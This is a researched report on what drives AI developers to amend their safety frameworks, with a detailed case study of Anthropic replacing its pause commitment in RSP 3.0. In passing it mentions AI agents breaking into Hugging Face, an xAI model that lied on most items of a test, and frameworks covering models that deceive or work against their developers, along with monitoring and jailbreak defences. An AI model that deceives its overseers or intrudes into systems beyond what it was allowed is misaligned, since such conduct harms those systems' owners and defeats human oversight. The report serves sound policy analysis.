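# What drives AI developers to amend their safety frameworks

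## What are safety frameworks, and how often have they been changed?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. The dangers are catastrophic, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or working against the people who run it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs in February 2025, after a pledge that many developers had made at a summit in Seoul the year before.

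Developers often amend their safety frameworks. Some revisions tighten the framework by requiring more of the company than the previous version did, others loosen it by requiring less, and many do a little of both. The reasons for these changes matter because a framework is mostly a promise about the future, and its value to outsiders depends on what could lead the company to change it.

### From a test to a safeguard

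A framework has three core parts. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger precautions. Tests, which developers usually call evaluations, show how close a model is to a threshold. Safeguards are the precautions, such as monitoring, filters against misuse, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

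OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in 2026. The Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it covers, including cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach this level. It then ran more evaluations and announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

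That finding brought duties with it. At the High level OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model. At the Critical level it also needs them while the model is still in development, when only its own staff and systems can use it. For Astra the company described defences against people who want to use the model for attacks, along with alignment tests (checks on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitoring of what it does. Such measures cost something. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that July.)

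By November OpenAI was grouping its safeguards by stage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research. During internal deployment, when staff use a model inside the company, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After release, the company shifts its focus to large-scale misuse and misbehaviour.

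OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations, decided what the results meant and chose the safeguards. OpenAI and other developers bring in outside testers or reviewers for some of these steps, but the basic arrangement is the same across the industry. A company can therefore change what its framework requires by redefining the threshold, testing differently, asking for different safeguards, or altering what happens when the safeguards are not ready.

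Thresholds take different forms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons by the kind of user a model could help. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers novel weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist.

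Anthropic will treat its threshold for AI that automates research as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities advancing at double both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must also be a plausible main cause of the doubling, so that further acceleration looks likely.

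"Double" the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of their models then grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold, because growth multiplies. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026.

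Safeguards can be just as detailed. Anthropic groups its own into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it first applied the third of these, ASL-3, which it designed mainly with chemical and biological weapons in mind. In October 2024 Anthropic had outlined four layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls, which fit the precautions to the customer
- classifiers, smaller AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass
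- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a procedure for closing new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions.

The security half of the plan dealt with theft. Its measures included requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights and constantly logging who accessed them.

Frameworks also vary in how firmly they tie thresholds to safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if it met one of two conditions. Either the model was far enough from the thresholds that existing safeguards were adequate, or it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had both put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had also committed from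 the start to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

For each threshold, the current version instead lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix adds commitments that depend on rivals. For instance, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field, it will delay a model that can automate research until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

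### Who may change the text

Most frameworks began as voluntary documents, and developers may rewrite their own. Anthropic calls the RSP "our voluntary framework" and a "living document" that it will keep updating. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors. The company must publish each new version, with a note of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic (2026) announced it.

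GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for three later laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Where such legal duties differ from the RSP, Anthropic handles them in separate compliance documents, so the company still controls the RSP.

### The main revisions

For Anthropic, the dates and descriptions below follow the changelog at the end of version 3.4.

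**Main versions of seven companies' frameworks (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI: to September 2025)**

| Company | Date | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | First version, with AI Safety Levels and a pause commitment |
| | 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | New capability thresholds; an overall case about a model's abilities in place of prescribed tests; full assessments every six months instead of three |
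| | 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the threshold for AI research split in two |
| | 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Wider group of insiders whom ASL-3 security need not stop |
| | 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Complete rewrite: company plans separate from industry recommendations; new risk reports and safety roadmap; pause commitment replaced by narrower commitments tied to competitors |
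| | 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Reworded threshold for automated research; statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| | 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| | 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for updates between risk reports |
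| | 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Threshold for automated research revised again; unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | First version, with four risk levels |
| | April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Two levels, High and Critical; persuasion no longer a tracked risk; new competitor clause, which lets OpenAI adjust safeguards in view of what rivals release |
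| | August 2026 | Rewrite under way | Press report of a new version in preparation |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 1 | First version |
| | February 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2 | Recommended security level for each threshold; new section on models that might deceive their developers |
| | September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews extended to some large internal deployments |
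| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | First versions | Each company's first framework |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft | First draft |
| | August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | Full version in place of the draft |

Anthropic has revised its framework most often, with nine versions in under three years. The pace has been uneven, with thirteen months between the first and second versions but six weeks between 2.1 and 2.2. After 3.0, the company issued four more versions in less than twenty weeks. The last of these, version 3.4, had been in effect for five months and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

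OpenAI revises its framework rarely and makes larger changes when it does. The April 2025 version came sixteen months after the beta, and Constantin reported the rewrite sixteen months after that, on 18 August 2026. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing thresholds, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 version. It is unclear whether the company has since published the new text. Google DeepMind's first two revisions came about eight months apart.

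The number of versions is only a rough measure of how much a framework has changed. Version 2.2 of the RSP amended a single footnote, whereas version 3.0 replaced the entire document. Companies also move material between a framework and the documents that accompany it. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has kept many of its concrete goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and described its safeguards in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It can change both without issuing a new version of the RSP. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had met its roadmap goal of launching a set of ambitious security research projects, so it replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

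The company has set itself softer rules for such changes. It will "strive to avoid" making a roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet the goal. It will either keep to the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next risk report. These reports also help outsiders track changes to the policy itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, opens with a list of changes to the RSP since the previous report, including the two revised thresholds and the rules on redaction.

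### Possible drivers

A driver, in what follows, is a cause that makes a revision happen or that shapes its timing or its content. Several can act on the same revision, and one may decide when a company changes its framework while another decides what the new text contains. There are nine main candidates:

- Lessons from use: staff who carry out a framework may find that some of its rules are ambiguous, impractical or badly aimed.
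- New evidence of danger: a test result or a real incident may reveal a risk that the existing text covers poorly.
- New uses of models: developers now let models act on their own for long periods and do research inside the company, and rules for a public chatbot may not fit that.
- Approaching launches: a company with a model close to a threshold has a reason to change the threshold, or the safeguards that go with it, before release.
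- Competition: a developer may not want to bear the cost and delay of precautions that its rivals do without.
- Politics: a new government may reward caution less, or speed more, than the one before it.
- Law and international pledges: a statute or a summit commitment may oblige companies to have a framework, to publish it or to cover certain subjects in it.
- Money: investors, owners and the suppliers of computing power may want products sooner, or may want the company to take fewer risks with its reputation.
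- Staff turnover: when the people who wrote or defended a rule leave, those who remain may care less about keeping it.

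## How can outsiders tell why a company changed its policy?

Outsiders rarely see the discussions that lead to a revision. To choose among the nine candidate drivers, they have five kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness: the reason the company gives, the date of the change, its wording, what current and former staff say, and the drawbacks the company accepted.

### Five kinds of evidence

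The stated rationale is the reason a developer gives publicly, usually in an announcement or changelog. A company is well placed to know why it acted, and it gives details for some of its reasons. When Anthropic removed a goal from its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026, it recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had completed the work thirteen days earlier. Anthropic had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the system with the reward programmes it ran for outside testers between 20 April and 11 September.

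Most explanations are less specific, and the company decides what goes into them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. Developers had published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to such things as a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. Someone who read only the developers' accounts could not have identified 64% of these changes. For 34% of the changes, the account named the commitment or its general type without explaining what had changed. The accounts did not mention the other 30% at all.

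In their accounts of the changes, developers failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For instance, Google DeepMind once tied a threshold for AI research to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version of its framework refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

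Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for why companies say less about what they loosen than about what they add. Specialisation may prevent anyone in a company from seeing every change, but then additions would go unmentioned as well. The pattern fits better with an organisation that keeps up a formal appearance for outsiders and says less about what it loosens. Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may simply be keener on what they have added. The figures are also somewhat uncertain. Zhu was the only human coder, and when language models were used to check the coding, their results often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part.

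Timing is easier to establish than motive. A revision soon after an accident, a rival's launch or a new law may be a response to it. Anthropic lists an effective date for each recent version of its RSP, but that date does not show when the company made its decision, and outsiders seldom know how long the drafting took. Some changes have no version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same label.

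The content of a change is probably the firmest evidence, because anyone with both texts can compare them, but it needs careful reading. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) distinguishes what a developer claims from what it concretely commits to. OpenAI's beta framework had a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the second version, according to Zhu, all that remains of this is a clause on third-party evaluation that OpenAI can use at its discretion. A quick reader would find support for outside scrutiny in both versions and might miss that the commitment had been removed.

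Public wording may also differ from what staff do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) points out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. A company may also weaken some wording because it has learned that the original commitment was badly calibrated. The paper notes that outsiders have difficulty telling adaptation from weakening without a changelog or a rationale.

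Testimony can fill some of these gaps, since insiders and former employees may know what colleagues said in private. It is most convincing when it is awkward for the speaker. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued for RSP 3.0, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls this the most revealing account of why the company changed course. The admission was uncomfortable, but it also supported Karnofsky's case for the new version, and he added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under the pressure.

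Insiders also disagree with each other. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a critic that the RSP's conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But Habryka says Karnofsky had described a weaker kind of commitment.

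Second-hand accounts of a departing employee's views are even weaker evidence. In a September 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, was not mainly expressing concerns about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) recounts that Coxon disavowed this account almost immediately.

A developer that gives up revenue, time or a technical lead to keep a rule probably takes the rule seriously. But outsiders can rarely measure how much it gave up, and the same decision may also benefit it. When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might cost such a company some sales and still protect its lead.

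### What each driver predicts

Research on older kinds of rules gives reason to expect both innocent and self-serving revisions. Schulz, Jennings and Patient (2008) treat the evolution of a law as an interplay between rules and problems, in which a rule attracts problems that people recognise and then take up, a process close to learning from use. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* makes a similar point about voluntary programmes, which often need new rules as they grow.

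Companies also adopt voluntary rules in response to outside pressure. Nash observes that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to its poor public image. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of that programme, concludes that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions because firms can take advantage of it. Responsible Care was a trade association's code for many firms, whereas an AI developer writes and amends its own framework, which if anything gives it more room to take advantage.

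The nine drivers should leave different marks on a framework.

| Driver | What to expect if it was at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from use | Repairs, in either direction, to clauses that staff had tried and found faulty | A change to a clause that nobody had yet applied |
| New evidence of danger | Additions or stricter wording in the area of the evidence | Changes only in unrelated areas |
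| New uses of models | Rules for internal deployment or for models that act alone for long periods | Changes only to rules for public release |
| Approaching launches | Looser wording, just before a release, in the clause the model would have triggered | An amended clause with no bearing on the model |
| Competition | Loosening of whatever slows a release; competitor clauses | Costly new duties that rivals do not share |
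| Politics | Similar changes at several companies after a change of government | The same changes before the political turn |
| Law and international pledges | Statutory wording, required subjects and dates close to a deadline | Changes on subjects that no law or pledge covers |
| Money | Changes near a funding round, share sale or supply deal, in clauses that affect revenue or reputation | A change that delays revenue and does nothing for reputation |
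| Staff turnover | Loss of a rule after the departure of the person who wrote or defended it | Loss of the rule while that person is still in charge |

Law is often the easiest driver to recognise. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of materially modifying its framework. Anthropic published its compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. In it, the company promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, wording that Zhu describes as almost verbatim from the statute. No other driver would give a reason to expect a deadline of exactly thirty days. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions, so outsiders cannot check when the sentence first appeared.

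Competition and lessons from use are much harder to separate. Staff may find a rule impractical because it slows a release, and then either driver could lead the company to loosen it. It helps to ask whether anyone had applied the rule. Lessons from use are a good explanation if testers had struggled with the rule and the company rewrote it so that they could follow it, but a weaker one if the rule had never come into play.

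A competitor clause is better evidence of why a company changed its policy, since a company can repair a faulty test without mentioning its rivals. Version 2 of Anthropic's RSP had such a clause. Under it, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

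### Comparing two explanations

Evidence favours one motive over another only to the extent that it is more likely if that motive is the real one. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first motive is the real one divided by its probability if the second is. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not help to choose between the two motives, even if it fits both well.

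Suppose a company amends a rule and says it learned from experience. It might say this 90% of the time if experience was the real motive, and 60% of the time if competition was. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the explanation favours experience only slightly. Now suppose the new text contains a competitor clause. If such clauses appear in 40% of revisions driven by competition and 5% of those driven by experience, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 in favour of competition.

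To combine the two, a reader multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. Even odds become 8 ÷ 1.5, or a little over 5 to 1 for competition. Starting odds of 4 to 1 for experience become only about 1.3 to 1 for competition. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The arithmetic mainly shows why an explanation that almost any company would give should move a reader less than an unusual clause.

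Multiplying the weights of separate pieces of evidence is only sound if each piece adds something new. If an announcement, an interview and posts by three employees all repeat the company's explanation, together they should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

### Where the inference goes wrong

Several causes often act at once. By the time Anthropic issued RSP 3.0 in February 2026, for example, it had two years of experience with the policy, strong rivals and a new state law to comply with. Showing that one of these factors was present does not rule out that the others also contributed. A stricter test is whether the company would have made the same change at the same time without that factor.

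What looks like the cause of a policy change may actually be an effect of it. A statute may share wording with a framework because legislators borrowed it from the company, which would fit GovAI's account of frameworks as a foundation for later laws. Comparing the dates of the two texts helps show who borrowed from whom. Dates help less with resignations, since someone may leave because they know a rule is about to be dropped. The resignation then comes before the revision, even though the decision to revise caused it. A company can likewise schedule a launch around a revision it has already planned.

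Leading developers release models so often that many revisions will fall close to a launch by chance. The timing is stronger evidence of a link if the new model would have triggered the amended clause.

Outsiders have no record of the revisions a company considered and rejected, and this gap is the hardest to fill. In *The Dynamics of Rules*, March, Schulz and Zhou (2000) could study how Stanford University's written rules evolved because they had a vast archive to search and code, covering everything from academic tenure to purchasing. AI developers publish only the versions they adopt. If competitors' releases prompted twenty proposals to loosen a framework and the board rejected nineteen, outsiders would see the one that passed and would not know how often the pressure had failed.

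Companies can also get round a rule without amending it. Gallagher describes how OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required, and defended the release by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A list of amendments would miss both episodes, so it understates how often a company's interests conflict with its framework.

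### The dispute over motives

In October 2026, people argued publicly about how far outsiders should go in inferring companies' motives. Anthropic had defended itself against a backlash over a leaked AI bill it had drafted. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was still not addressing the central issue. He listed nine things that troubled him about its conduct, including RSP 3.0, the compliance framework and the bill.

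Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic, and remarked that any decision "can always be portrayed as a nefarious scheme". His reasoning is sound, because if a critic attributes every loosening to greed and every tightening to public relations, that explanation fits whatever the company does, and no revision can count as evidence for it. The same problem arises when a defender attributes every tightening to conscience and every loosening to realism.

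Amodei's best example was the delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, Anthropic had the models in February but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks ready. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who work on cyber defence. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to wait that long, although one that feared being blamed for a serious attack might.

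Critics answer that a company's account of itself is weak evidence, since the company would defend its record whatever its motives. Gallagher also objects that developers write their own rules and then judge their own performance against them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes a position in between. He accepts that the nine decisions were costly and does not think any was a nefarious scheme, but he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of which the public could not see, left Anthropic no real choice.

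Amodei's nine decisions are evidence of how much Anthropic cares about safety in general, and they can reasonably affect a reader's initial judgement of its motives. But none of them was an amendment to the RSP, so they do not explain why a particular clause changed. When Calvin did raise the frameworks, Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. A company would want flexibility both to correct bad rules and to keep up with rivals, so his answer barely favours one explanation over the other. Which rules the company made flexible, and whether its staff had tried to apply them first, matter more.

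## Why did Anthropic give up its commitment to pause in February 2026?

Anthropic's RSP 3.0 has left a fuller public record than any other revision of a safety framework. On 24 February 2026 the company published the new policy and an announcement explaining it. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the work, published a long post giving his own views, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, spoke to Time magazine. All three defended dropping the pause commitment but emphasised different reasons.

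### What the old policy required

Anthropic's old commitment to pause was limited. In version 2.2 of the RSP, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The detailed rules set out several steps before a pause.

If Anthropic's testers could not show that a new model was far enough below a threshold that called for ASL-3 safeguards, the company would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that offered the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one. It would delete the weights if the danger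 was theft.

Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it had ASL-3 security in place, and it would pause any training run that reached that level of ability. The training rule depended only on the security half of ASL-3, so if the company had protected the weights but not finished its defences against misuse, it could keep training and would only have to hold back the release.

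After Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, the pause commitment mattered mainly for the next level, where the policy was vague. One threshold was the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the standard of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme. Anthropic expected a model with this ability to need ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not said what those were. It promised to describe them before it trained or deployed such a model. If it failed to work them out in time, it would have to stop before reaching the threshold.

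According to GovAI, the original RSP also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 widened this exception into the competitor clause, which could apply if just one dangerous rival lacked equivalent safeguards. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although the company had put the condition in a footnote.

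### What replaced it

As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals didn't have them. Under RSP 3.0, it starts from less demanding safeguards and promises to go further only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share recommendations for detecting such threats with policymakers. Its much stricter recommendation for the whole industry is that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. That would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting weights against states. Under the old policy, Anthropic had presented this kind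 of security as its own obligation.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace or greatly speed up large, leading research groups in fields such as weapons development or AI.

**Anthropic's commitments related to competitors in RSP 3.0**

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic would need | What it promises |
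|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
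| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and could not show that all its rivals were careful. Karnofsky thinks the current race is much like this, since some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He sees the appendix as a signal of intentions and expects it to have little effect, good or bad. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.1.

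In exchange for the flexibility, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Its risk reports cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that could pose significant extra risks, and in them the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If a major part of its case for going ahead is that rivals would create much the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules keep part of the old escape clause, which required a similar admission of risk and similar lobbying.

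The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable". One is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company grades its own progress in public and does not promise to delay a model if it misses a goal.

Outside experts may also review the risk reports, in a version with few or no redactions, and publish their comments. Anthropic requires this only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Karnofsky admits that the requirement should ideally apply earlier. He explains that outside review was experimental, Anthropic was still looking for suitable reviewers, and the team had not had time to refine the threshold.

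### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic said that since 2023 the RSP had pushed it to build better classifiers and encouraged rivals to adopt similar frameworks. It also described three problems.

The first reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that its staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

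Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels, citing as an example RAND's view that Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

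In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change mainly to competition. It describes a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has "not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

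Karnofsky's explanation focuses more on how the policy worked inside the company. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, soon after joining Anthropic full-time. He wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. He did not think current models posed a high catastrophic risk, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely.

Karnofsky argues that ASL-3 worked because its main goal, robust protection against jailbreaks, was difficult but achievable. That led departments with different priorities to cooperate on classifiers that could annoy customers. He thinks the goals for ASL-4 were too remote to have that effect. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He compares the new roadmap to a runner's goal of beating a personal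 best in a 5-kilometre race, which leads to a faster finish than trying to set a world record.

The old rules also created the pressure he described to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, since the opposite finding would have forced a costly pause. He hoped a risk report would make honesty easier because a worrying conclusion would not automatically stop the company's work.

Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), an index entry for Time's article, quotes Kaplan as saying that Anthropic did not feel unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the interview, he denied that the company had given in to market incentives.

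These accounts are compatible, but they differ on what might have saved the commitment. If competition was the main problem, an agreement among the leading developers or a law that bound them all could have solved it. If the policy was badly designed, it would have needed changing even without serious rivals.

### How critics responded

Many critics objected less to the new rules than to what Anthropic had led them to believe about the old ones. Employees had told Oliver Habryka that the policy bound the company, and he and others who commented on Karnofsky's post thought Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise. One commenter wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that made it pause. Some had relied on that rule when making career decisions.

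Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but said he had never expected an entirely new kind of policy to change only in its details, since other projects of his had ended up almost unrecognisable. He was also surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made plans because of it. His own earlier writing supported both sides. In one essay, he said that developers would delay a model if necessary to get safeguards in place, but later suggested escape clauses for cases where a less careful rival was close to building more capable models.

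Another critic argued that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought it was a good idea, because otherwise they would rewrite the policy. Evan Hubinger, who had once defended the RSP's conditions as very clear, answered that the policy did specify when Anthropic would pause, even though the company could change it. He agreed that outsiders should now expect less from such policies. Their success had always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

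Zvi Mowshowitz also treated the revision as a question of trust. By October 2026, he was describing Anthropic more generally as "a frustrating company" that takes stands that hurt it but also makes deeply disappointing decisions. In his view, it can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough.

GovAI's verdict was more favourable, though its first reaction was rather negative. Its researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund considered three ways Anthropic could have handled safeguards it could not complete in time. It could have paused and fallen behind; kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that it was adding little to the overall risk; or dropped the commitment, explained why and added other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not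 keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits a high risk but justifies the release would attract less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the looser commitments without the new reports. In their view, Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval for its most capable models. They argued that if the real obstacle was a collective action problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

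Williams and Freund were less troubled than others partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the revision changed what the company said more than what it would have done. But even a promise that a company would probably break can influence what it does, because breaking it openly is embarrassing.

### Which explanations fit

Anthropic's experience using its framework explains well what it added. Its staff wrote a long report on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, found the exercise useful, and made such reports a regular requirement. The roadmap likewise builds on Anthropic's experience that a public target helps get work done.

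Experience with the policy is a weaker explanation for the loss of the pause commitment. Staff had gained some experience by trying to prepare for ASL-4, but they had not had to apply the pause rule to a model at that level. Their difficulties gave Anthropic a reason to change the policy but did not determine what the change should be. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause while setting clearer thresholds or more realistic intermediate goals.

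Ambiguous test results alone do not explain why Anthropic gave up the commitment. The old policy was deliberately cautious. It required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise, so poor tests would have made a pause more likely. This caution became a problem because Anthropic did not want to stop on uncertain evidence while other companies carried on.

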